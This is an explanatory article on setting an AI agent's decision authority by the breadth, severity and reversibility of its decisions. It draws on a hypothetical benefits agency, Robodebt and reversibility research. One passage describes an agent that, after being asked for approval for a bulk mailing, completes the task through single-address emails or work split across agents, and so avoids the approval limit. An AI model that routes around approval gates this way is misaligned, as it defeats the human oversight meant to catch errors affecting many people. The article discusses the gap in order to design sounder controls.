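# Setting an AI's decision authority by how many people each decision affects

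## What it means to set an AI's authority by how many people a decision affects

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that produces text and also takes actions, such as changing a record or sending a payment. An organisation that uses one must settle which decisions the agent makes alone and which go to a person. A common rule is that the more people a decision affects, and the harder it is to undo, the less autonomy the AI gets. Company risk schemes, government guidance and European AI law all contain parts of this rule, though they do not always count the same things.

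A hypothetical benefits agency has 400,000 claimants and an AI that makes 2,000 claim decisions each working day. The AI finds that an applicant earns too much to qualify, which raises the question of whether it may deny the claim. It also finds signs of undetected fraud and works out a new fraud threshold, the score above which the agency stops a payment and investigates. Denying the claim would affect one applicant, while the new threshold would apply to all 400,000 claimants as soon as someone saved the setting.

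The rule only ranks the two decisions, giving the AI less autonomy over the threshold than over the denial. It doesn't specify how much autonomy the AI should have over either, so an agency could follow the rule and still let the AI make both decisions alone, or neither.

### The terms

Decision authority is the right to make a decision take effect without someone else's approval. A caseworker who can deny a claim without approval has this authority, while a trainee who needs a supervisor to approve each denial does not, however sound their judgement. An AI's autonomy level is how far it acts without a person, ranging from acting only on command to acting with only monitoring.

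Breadth is the number of people whose situation one decision can change, which is one for the denial and 400,000 for the threshold. Severity is how bad the effect is for each of them. Here the denial may rank higher, since a denied applicant can lose the rent money while most claimants never notice a new threshold. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects, and how much time, money and effort that takes. The agency can restore the old threshold in minutes, but two weeks of missed payments are harder to repair.

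Human rights practice uses the same three measures under other names. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition for companies that report on human rights, calls them "scale", "scope" and "irremediability". Scale is the gravity of an impact, scope is the number of people it affects or could affect, and irremediability is how hard it would be for those people to get back what they had. Any one of the three is enough to make an impact severe, so a wrongful denial that makes one family lose its home counts as severe even though it affects only that family.

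Article 7 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists similar criteria for adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk category, including the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect multiple persons, and whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse. Two more criteria fit benefit claimants closely: whether people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, and whether they are in a weak position relative to the organisation that uses the AI. Both can affect how badly an error hurts people, though not how many people it affects.

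Anyone comparing schemes has to check how each one defines its terms. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, defines "scale" as the number of people, files, records or services that an action directly touches. This is nearly the opposite of the UN usage, and narrower than breadth as defined above. An edit to the fraud threshold directly touches one setting, so it would score low on scale, and the 400,000 claimants would fall under a separate heading for how much else depends on the component.

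A tier is a class of decisions that share the same autonomy level and the same controls. A working example appears in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an AI agent and first scored every type of ticket on severity, on reversibility, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

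- About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, are minor and fully reversible. The agent closes these with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- The last 10% covers production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions. The agent does not touch them.

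Dayos had no separate question about the number of people affected. That number may have counted toward severity, since a bad production deployment can affect every user at once, but a scheme that counts it only there does not distinguish a grave harm to one person from a mild harm to thousands.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) graded automation on a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Many recent schemes for AI agents borrow the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Each level is named after the role left to the agent's user. The table follows one benefit claim through all five levels, using examples modelled on those that *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin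 and Balta, 2026) gives for public offices at each level.

| Level and role of the person | Control the level requires | One claim at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person plans the work and calls on the AI, or approves its actions beforehand | A caseworker assesses the claim and asks the AI to find the income rule that applies. The AI finds it and stops. |
| 2. Collaborator | Either side can hand work to the other, and both see the same record of progress | The AI drafts the assessment while the caseworker checks the applicant's address. The caseworker then rewrites part of the draft and takes over the income calculation. |
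| 3. Consultant | The person can give detailed advice, beyond a yes or no | The AI plans and carries out the assessment. It asks the caseworker whether seasonal earnings count as regular income, and continues with the answer. |
| 4. Approver | The AI seeks approval for consequential actions, on conditions the person can set | The AI completes the file and writes the denial letter, which stays in the system until a caseworker approves it. |
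| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | The AI denies the claim and sends the letter. A supervisor reads the activity log and can shut the system down. |

The role names are easy to misread because an older scale uses similar names for the AI's role. Morris and colleagues proposed that scale in 2023, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists its levels, in order, as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. "Consultant" is level 2 on that scale and describes the AI, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it is level 3 and describes the caseworker.

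An autonomy level does not by itself determine who holds decision authority. At level 4, that also depends on which decisions the agency lists as consequential. If it lists all denials, a caseworker has authority over them, but if it lists only denials above a certain sum, the AI decides the rest. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may struggle to recognise consequential actions unless someone has specified them in advance, and they worry that a disengaged approver will approve actions without checking them.

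Level 5 also comes in a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, from Feng and colleagues, the observer can only read the log and switch the system off. In the loose version, from Safin and Balta, a supervisor can review the exceptions that the system flags, and intervene. A benefits agency that has to hear appeals would probably need the loose version.

### Autonomy as a design choice

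Feng and colleagues argue that an AI's autonomy need not follow from its ability. They take one agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, and give it one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Then they describe how it would handle that request at each of the five levels, changing only the user's role. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy because its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

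They also separate autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the claim into a procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. A reviewer first rates what the agent can technically do on a five-level scale. That rating caps the autonomy the agent can receive. The reviewer then chooses the permitted level, on a second five-level scale, by weighing potential impact, reversibility, accountability and the available safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the application goes back for redesign. The company has held one of its data engineering agents below the level its capability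 would have allowed.

Products on the market show the same freedom of choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that a single product often spans several levels. Ordinary chat may run at level 1 while the same product's "deep research" function runs anywhere from level 3 to level 5. On business platforms, the AI typically works at level 1 or 2 while staff build an agent, and the finished agent often works at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a database changes.

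An AI's authority can't be separated entirely from its capability. Morris and colleagues tie higher autonomy to advances in capability, and Safin and Balta point out that a task that needs an approver with a weaker model may be safe with an observer with a stronger one. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for rating an agent also depends on capability, because it assigns the level according to the least human help the agent needs to reach a set score. The separation is most defensible in Zheng and colleagues' version, where capability sets a ceiling and the organisation chooses a level beneath it. Even if the agency's AI set fraud thresholds as well as any official, the agency could still withhold the authority to change them.

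An agent's autonomy level is also a poor measure of risk on its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. Judged on actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Safin and Balta add that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. A director who signs off on the new fraud threshold may catch a mistake, but the approval doesn't reduce the number of claimants or make missed payments easier to repair. The rule therefore treats the number of people affected and the reversibility of the action as fixed, and adjusts the autonomy level to fit them.

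### Why organisations like the rule

Much of the appeal of this approach is practical. Zheng and colleagues note that lawyers and risk officers often assess autonomy alongside engineers, and that people apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. People can follow a rule like "Wide and permanent decisions go to a person" without technical training.

It is also easy to turn into a scoring form. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", which ranges from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier regardless of its other scores, and so does level 5 autonomy. None of the twelve dimensions measures how often the agent is right. Because the form rates the agent as a whole, the benefits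 agency would have to score denials and threshold changes separately to treat them differently.

An organisation can use the rule before it has any record of the AI's accuracy, and a simple formula shows why that is attractive. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows the structure of credit-risk models to write expected harm as a product:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

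Blast radius here means the records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's reach. Severity includes reversibility, which is the chance that someone detects the harm and can then repair it. On the first day of operation, the agency can read the blast radius off its register of claimants and make a fair estimate of severity. It has little evidence about the likelihood of a harmful action, because such actions are rare and past data goes out of date as fraudsters change their methods. The rule therefore sets restrictions by blast radius and severity, and uses human involvement to reduce the likelihood of harm. IMDA similarly treats reversibility as a factor in the impact of an error and autonomy as a factor in its likelihood. The drawback of the rule is that an excellent AI and a poor one start under the same restrictions.

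Organisations already apply similar rules to their staff. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon describes its long-held distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that staff can reverse and so make quickly and locally, and "one-way doors", which call for a more methodical process. That distinction depends only on reversibility. In most public offices, authority depends on how many people a decision affects, so a caseworker signs a single denial but a change of policy goes to a director. Zheng and colleagues make the broader point that organisations routinely require employees to get approval for tasks they are fully able to do alone.

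The rule is weak because it is applied to each decision separately. An AI that decides 2,000 claims a day decides 400,000 in 200 working days, as many as the agency has claimants. If the same flaw affects all those decisions, together they can harm as many people as one bad threshold, even though no single decision affects enough people to require human approval.

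## Deciding what counts as one decision and counting the people it affects

An organisation can't count the people a decision affects until it defines what one decision is. A case decision, such as denying a claim, is about one person or file. A rule decision, such as setting a new fraud threshold or adopting a new version of the AI model, determines how the organisation will treat many later cases. Every case decision applies some rule, so the same event can often be classed as either.

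### One denial, counted three ways

Suppose the benefits agency's AI denies a claim from a woman who picks fruit in summer and earns nothing in winter. To qualify, a claimant's monthly income must stay below a threshold. The AI averages her summer wages over the year and gets a monthly income slightly above the threshold.

Counted as a case, the denial affects her and whoever lives on her income. With a partner and two children, that makes four people.

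If we count the decision as a rule, it affects all 400,000 claimants. The AI averages everyone's income before it applies the threshold, using the same method that led to her losing the benefit.

A third way to count treats the release of a new model version as one decision. The model that averages incomes also reads payslips, looks for fraud and writes letters, and a new version can change how it does all of these, including tasks nobody meant to change. The count stays at about 400,000 people, since that is all the agency's claimants, but the release can now affect every decision the agency makes about them. If the supplier sells the same version to other agencies, its decision to release that version can affect their claimants too.

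A workable convention is to count only the cases a decision newly settles. A denial under an existing rule settles one case, while adopting the averaging method settles every case it will be applied to, so whoever adopts it needs authority for that number of people. If each denial were instead counted as affecting everyone the model affects, each of the 2,000 daily decisions would score 400,000, and the count could no longer be used to distinguish a denial from a change of threshold.

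### Who belongs in the count

Most of the 400,000 claimants earn the same amount every month, or nothing, so averaging doesn't change their result. Suppose it could change the result for the 60,000 with irregular earnings, and it does push 9,000 of them over the threshold. Breadth counts everyone whose result could change, so here it is 60,000. But the agency has to assign authority before the method takes effect, when the only figure it knows for certain is the 400,000. It should start from that figure and lower it only as it gathers evidence.

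It is harder to decide which indirect effects to count. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of families fell into debt after a risk-scoring system singled them out, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. Counting only benefit recipients would have left those children out. But tracing every consequence would never end, so it makes sense to list claimants' dependants separately and describe more remote effects in words.

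Some steps are left out of the count because nobody calls them decisions. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined those rated riskier more closely. When two civil society groups challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", and withdrew it before a court could hear the case. By that description the tool's breadth was zero, even though it determined how much scrutiny each applicant faced.

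Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation leaves a similar gap. As Palmiotto explains, it restricts automated decisions only when they concern an individual, have legal or similarly significant effects, and involve no human. Automation usually splits a decision into segments and leaves a person in charge of one of them. An agency that used the legal definition to count its AI's decisions would therefore miss most of what the AI does.

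### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how two Dutch public services gradually stopped deciding cases by hand. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students and judged each one individually. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

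The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store data and print letters. Each automated step then forced the agency to standardise the step before it. Standard letters required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which in turn required standard forms. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and no official looked at an application unless the student objected.

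Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a speeding violation. After that, cameras recorded the violation and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might once have paid less, but the new law didn't allow for that.

Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases but the software narrows their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and discretion belongs to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a law into software. They choose which definition to use, what a vague term means and which databases to connect. They also chose how the grant system treated students' travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that choice.

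Bovens and Zouridis conclude that building such a system is "in fact a form of legislation", and most of the checks they propose apply to the design. They want any new rule reviewed before it goes into software, to bring out the policy choices hidden in it. They also want continuing supervision by parliament or the audit office, and decision trees that the public can read. For people whom the rule fits badly, they suggest hardship clauses and a right to have a staff member look at the case.

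At the benefits agency, a caseworker who approves each denial can check whether the AI averaged the fruit picker's wages correctly, but cannot decide whether the agency should average wages at all. Whoever can change the method has that authority, so the agency has to check its use there. The argument is strongest for offices that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether it holds for work such as teaching, nursing or policing.

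Their systems also followed rules that somebody had written, whereas an AI model can pick up a rule that nobody wrote. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, on whose work they build, observed in 1980 that the routines of frontline officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out". An AI that starts to treat one-off bonuses as regular income has made a policy in this sense. One caseworker's habit affects only that caseworker's files, but the AI applies its policy to every claimant, and nobody will have asked for the authority to adopt it. The agency can find such a rule only by looking for patterns in past case decisions.

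### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated attempt to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not an AI model, but it shows that counting the people affected by a single case can give a far smaller number than counting everyone affected by the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview at length.

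For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers checked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, where doubts remained, required employers to supply detailed pay records.

Robodebt replaced most of this with an automated process:

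1. The system compared the employer's figure for the year with what the recipient had declared, and told the recipient to go online and explain any difference.
2. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period. Employers often gave the whole financial year as the period.
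3. Wherever the averaged income was higher than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system inferred an overpayment and raised a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

A person might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and correctly declare no income for the other 13 fortnights. The employer reports $13,000 for the year. The system averages this to $500 for each of the 26 fortnights, so it counts $500 of undeclared income in every fortnight without work. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so this person owed nothing.

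Recipients now had to do the checking that officers used to do. They had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to force people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect averaging to settle most cases by default.

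In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

By then newspapers had reported many plainly wrong debts, but the department kept averaging until November 2019. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because averaging alone couldn't prove what anyone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, so the appeals corrected case decisions without changing the rule decision. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

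The scheme ended once lawyers examined the rule itself. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on such data. It later repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In the class action that followed, the judge declared in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) that decisions based only on averaged tax data were not validly made, which settled the question for the whole group at once. A second settlement added $475 million in compensation in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more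 than $2.4 billion.

Counted case by case, each of these debts would have had a breadth of one, or a few more with the household included. On that count, an organisation that restricted automation by breadth alone could have let the system run unattended. Counting everyone affected by the decision to adopt the rule would have given a breadth of several hundred thousand. This could easily have been estimated in advance, because the proposal that went to Cabinet already planned 866,857 reviews.

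Later counts differ because they measure different things. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives the number of reviews in each phase of the scheme. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) counts people with unlawful debts, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* counts people due compensation under the second settlement.

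| What is counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients per case decision | 1 | |
| Reviews planned before launch | 866,857 | *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* |
| Reviews in the three main phases | 1,149,190 | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, added up |
| People with unlawfully asserted debts | about 433,000 | Beach |
| People who paid some of that money | about 381,000 | Beach |
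| People due compensation from 2026 | about 125,000 | AAP News |

There were more reviews than planned, partly because the government twice extended the scheme to further income years. Each extension was a separate rule decision and needed a new count. Reviews also outnumber people with unlawful debts, presumably because some people faced reviews for several years and others explained the difference. The 433,000 excludes people who cleared themselves, but the Royal Commission found that proving they owed nothing was stressful and slow. A scheme that puts the burden of proof on the people it checks therefore affects all of them, including those who owe nothing.

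The 2026 settlement also covered indirect effects. Beach allowed claims from people who had developed a recognised psychiatric illness because of a group member's death, and noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. Any estimate made in 2015 would probably have left these people out.

A correct count would not have been enough to prevent the harm, because the decision about the rule did go to people with the authority to make it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a committee of Cabinet approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, within a package that was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The committee could see how many reviews the department planned, but the proposal didn't mention averaging, the method that would make so many of those reviews wrong. It also left out advice from government lawyers that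 averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider establishing a body to audit automated decisions. Bovens and Zouridis had asked for much the same 21 years earlier.

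### Splitting one wide action into many narrow ones

Robodebt involved an easily identified decision to adopt a rule. An AI agent can affect as many people without such a decision, by repeating a narrow action. Suppose the benefits agency requires a person's approval for any message to more than 500 people, and its AI has to tell 10,000 claimants about a new form. A single mailing to all of them would need approval, but 10,000 separate emails would not, even if the claimants received the same text on the same morning. In either case, a wrong deadline in the text would mislead all 10,000.

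This can happen without any intent to evade the limit. The email tool may accept only one address at a time, or the agent may try the mailing, be asked for approval, and finish the task with the one tool that still works. The work may also be split among several agents with separate counts, or spread over time, since 500 emails a day for 20 days reach the same 10,000 people. AURA-Eval's measure of scale would count each email as one.

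Existing rules face this problem too. Procurement rules commonly forbid officials to split a purchase to keep it under an approval limit. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, measures catastrophic harm by what arises from a "single incident", so applying it also requires deciding where one incident ends.

The obvious remedy is to add up all actions that share an instruction, a template or a trigger, whichever agent carries them out. But the agency's AI might also answer 10,000 individual questions from claimants over a few months, and counting those replies as one action would require a director's approval for ordinary correspondence. A useful test is how many messages would be wrong if the shared element were wrong. Every copy of the announcement would be wrong, because they all share the same text. The replies share only the model, so how many would go wrong together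 depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. They are better treated as separate case decisions under a limit on their combined effect.

### A procedure for counting

Before the benefits agency assigns a decision to a tier, it can use three steps to count the people the decision affects. The proposal to average incomes is the example here.

One step is to find the common cause, which is whatever someone would have to correct to stop the same mistake from reaching the next person. If the AI misread one figure on the fruit picker's payslip, correcting her file is enough, and the count covers only that case. If the averaging is at fault, the common cause is the method. If the AI misreads every payslip in a certain format, the common cause is probably the model version.

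**The agency should list everyone the decision reaches in a stated period.** The period should be at least as long as an error could plausibly run before someone stopped it, and a year is a reasonable start. The register of current claimants is incomplete because new applicants will arrive during the year and some changes reopen old files. Robodebt went back to income from 2010–11, so it reached people who had long since left the benefit system and moved house. The agency also has to count people rather than decisions, since many of the AI's decisions in a year will concern the same claimants.

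**Record the range of uncertainty.** The agency can run the old and new methods on last year's files and see whose result changes. That gives an estimate, which will be off if this year's claimants differ from last year's or if the wage records are incomplete. A low and a high figure are more honest than a single number. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

| People affected within a year | Low | High | Basis |
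|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to averaging | 440,000 | 470,000 | Register plus a forecast of new applicants |
| Earnings irregular enough for averaging to change the result | 55,000 | 90,000 | Wage records, incomplete for casual work |
| Result actually changes | 7,000 | 20,000 | Both methods run on last year's files |
| Others in those households | 7,000 | 30,000 | 1 to 1.5 people per claimant |

The second row gives the breadth of the decision. If the agency's strictest tier began at 75,000 people, that threshold would fall inside the range, and it would be safer to place the decision in the strictest tier until better wage records narrowed the estimate. Without wage records, the agency couldn't calculate the second row and would have to use the first.

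## Judging whether a decision can be undone

The benefits agency can't tell from the number of people a decision affects how long they will stay affected. It can restore a fraud threshold faster than it can restore the payments that threshold stopped, and calling the whole change "reversible" hides that difference. It therefore helps to rate the parts of reversibility separately.

### Five things to rate

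The obvious part of this judgment is whether the decision can be undone at all. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The paper also sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom to allow in each. The examples from the agency are invented.

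| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the agency | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | The AI reads a payslip | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that nobody outside has seen changed | It edits a draft and keeps the old version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | It pays slightly too little and adds the rest next time | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
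| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | It closes a claim that only a caseworker can reopen | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | It emails a claimant's file to a stranger | Never act alone |

An undo command can erase later changes along with the one it is meant to reverse. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes every time. The agency would have the same problem if it removed a wrong fraud flag by restoring last month's database, because it would lose every change of address made since then. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface that shows which steps a rollback would restore and marks those it can't, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

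Undoing a mistake includes repairing whatever followed from it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. If the AI wrongly records that a claimant has moved abroad, and other offices end her housing support and health cover because of that record, correcting the record repairs little of the harm.

Most reversals also have a time limit. Suppose the fruit picker's landlord can start eviction proceedings after eight weeks without rent. Until then, paying the arrears repairs most of the harm. The agency can still reopen her claim in the ninth week, but it is too late to prevent an eviction. Canada's federal scale for automated decisions rates how long the effects last together with how reversible they are.

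Reversibility also depends on who has to start the repair. If repair starts only when the harmed person complains, it will miss many people. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact at all. An agency that finds its own errors and pays without waiting for an appeal has a more reversible process, even if the legal remedy is the same.

The remaining question is whether the person is made whole. Restoring a benefit returns the money but doesn't undo an eviction, and the agency's records would show the case as corrected either way. The agency might rate three decisions like this:

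| | New fraud threshold | Wrongful denial | File emailed to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an undo exist? | Yes for the setting, but stopped payments need separate repair | Yes, reopen the claim and pay arrears | No |
| What does it cost? | Minutes for the setting, weeks of staff time for the payments | A few hours of staff time, plus arrears | No clear upper limit |
| When does the window close? | When the first claimant misses the rent for too long | After eight weeks without rent | When the stranger opens the file |
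| Who must act? | An official, then many caseworkers | The claimant or an auditor | The stranger, who may refuse |
| Is the person made whole? | Only if payment comes in time | Only if payment comes in time | No |

If the five answers were averaged, an easy undo could offset the loss of someone's home. Waghmare and Sufi instead classify each action by its most serious effect, and they treat any action their system doesn't recognise as irreversible. That default is sensible, but the ratings still depend on judgement. When one of the two re-rated 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

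Finer ratings also take more work to maintain. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that sorts actions by reversibility and impact. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones become a maintenance burden. The agency could apply the full five-part rating only to types of decision and give each claim the rating of its type.

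### Why approval doesn't make a decision reversible

According to Safin and Balta, reversibility depends on how the tool works and how hard a rollback would be in practice, regardless of who authorises the action. Drafts and pending records are easy to roll back, while payments and updates to an official record are hard to undo.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, state a similar argument formally. They consider an agent that has already acted when its user changes the instructions, and ask what it costs to bring the world into line with the new ones:

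- An action that changed nothing, such as reading a file, costs nothing to undo.
- A reversible action costs whatever its exact inverse costs. If the agent created a file, it deletes the file.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, so some cost is unavoidable. The agent can cancel a ticket but still has to pay the fee.
- After an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions at any cost.

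The proof follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so it clarifies the idea more than it tests it. In practice, it means that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once it has happened. Better tools can, for instance by offering a cancellation function or by moving the irreversible step to the end of the process.

Safin and Balta call one such change "write staging." The AI saves its denial as a pending record, which anyone with access can discard, and a separate step later makes it official. An approver who reads the pending record can easily stop a mistake, but only because the denial was staged. Once the approver makes the denial official, it is as hard to undo as it would have been without approval.

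Reversibility does depend on who would have to undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi rate actions on this basis, so an agent may be unable to reverse a deletion that an administrator with more permissions could reverse in a minute. The agency should therefore ask who can reverse a denial, and treat who approved it as evidence of how likely the denial is to be wrong.

### What waiting is worth

Two papers explain why an irreversible decision calls for more caution than its average outcome suggests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible options too often, even if the planners are not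 particularly risk-averse.

Clearing an old forest can't be undone, so preserving it for now leaves time to learn what it is worth, and it can still be turned into a road or a farm next year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the expected gain from delaying an irreversible decision until more information arrives.

Suppose the AI is about to deny a claim, and the denial has a 90% chance of being right. A correct denial gains 10 and a wrong one loses 60, in arbitrary units that include harm to the claimant. Waiting for a wage record loses 1 but shows whether the denial is correct, so the agency then denies the claim only if it is.

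| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no undo | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3 |
| Wait, then act only if right | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Act now, where undoing a mistake limits its total loss to 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

A conventional analysis that compares only acting now with never acting would favor the denial, since 3 is more than 0. But acting now yields 5 less than waiting, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The last row shows why reversible decisions suit an AI acting alone. When mistakes are easy to repair, checking every case first loses more than it saves. Acting now beats waiting as long as the total loss from a mistake, including repair, stays below 10.

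Waiting is worthwhile only if the agency learns something. If it learns nothing from the wage record, the delay lowers the expected value by 1, to 2. If it can identify even half of the wrong denials from the record, waiting is worth 5, compared with 3 for deciding now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, similarly distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A firm that waits can watch the technology improve, but it learns how the technology works in its own organisation only by trying it. By the same reasoning, the agency would learn less from setting aside a proposed fraud threshold for six months than from running it on last year's cases.

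Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but allows more warming. While a claim is pending, the applicant has no more income than if the agency had denied it, so the cost of waiting may be far above 1. If it exceeds 6, the agency does better to act now, even if it can't undo the decision. Paying the applicant provisionally lets the agency still approve or deny the claim later, though it may have to recover money the applicant has already spent.

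*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. The effect can also be small. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. So an agency that doesn't know how much a wrongful denial harms a family should probably estimate that first.

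### How slow detection defeats reversibility

The 8.5 in the example assumes that the agency always finds its mistakes in time. If it finds only a share *q* of them early enough for repair to limit the loss to 5, and the rest cause the full loss of 60, acting now is worth 3 + 5.5*q*. That beats waiting only if *q* is above about 91%. An agency that misses one mistake in five therefore has little reason to skip the check, even if repair works well.

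For a stream of decisions, a simple product gives the number of people harmed before the agency stops the error:

people harmed before a halt = decisions per day × error rate × days to detection

If the AI makes 2,000 decisions a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and nobody notices for 50 working days, the errors affect 2,000 × 0.01 × 50 = 1,000 people. If someone notices after one day, they affect 20. The formula assumes that the error rate is steady, that each wrong decision affects a different person, and that the agency stops as soon as it detects the problem. But Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers had reported its errors, so the count of days should run until the errors stop.

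The number of people harmed understates the damage from delay. If the 1,000 errors are all wrongful denials spread over fifty working days, or ten weeks, about 200 people have gone eight weeks or more without money by the time of the halt. That is long enough for landlords like the fruit picker's to begin eviction. If staff need four more weeks to find and pay everyone, the figure rises to about 600. Doubling the time to detection doubles both the number of people harmed and the average time they have gone without money at the halt, so the total time without money quadruples.

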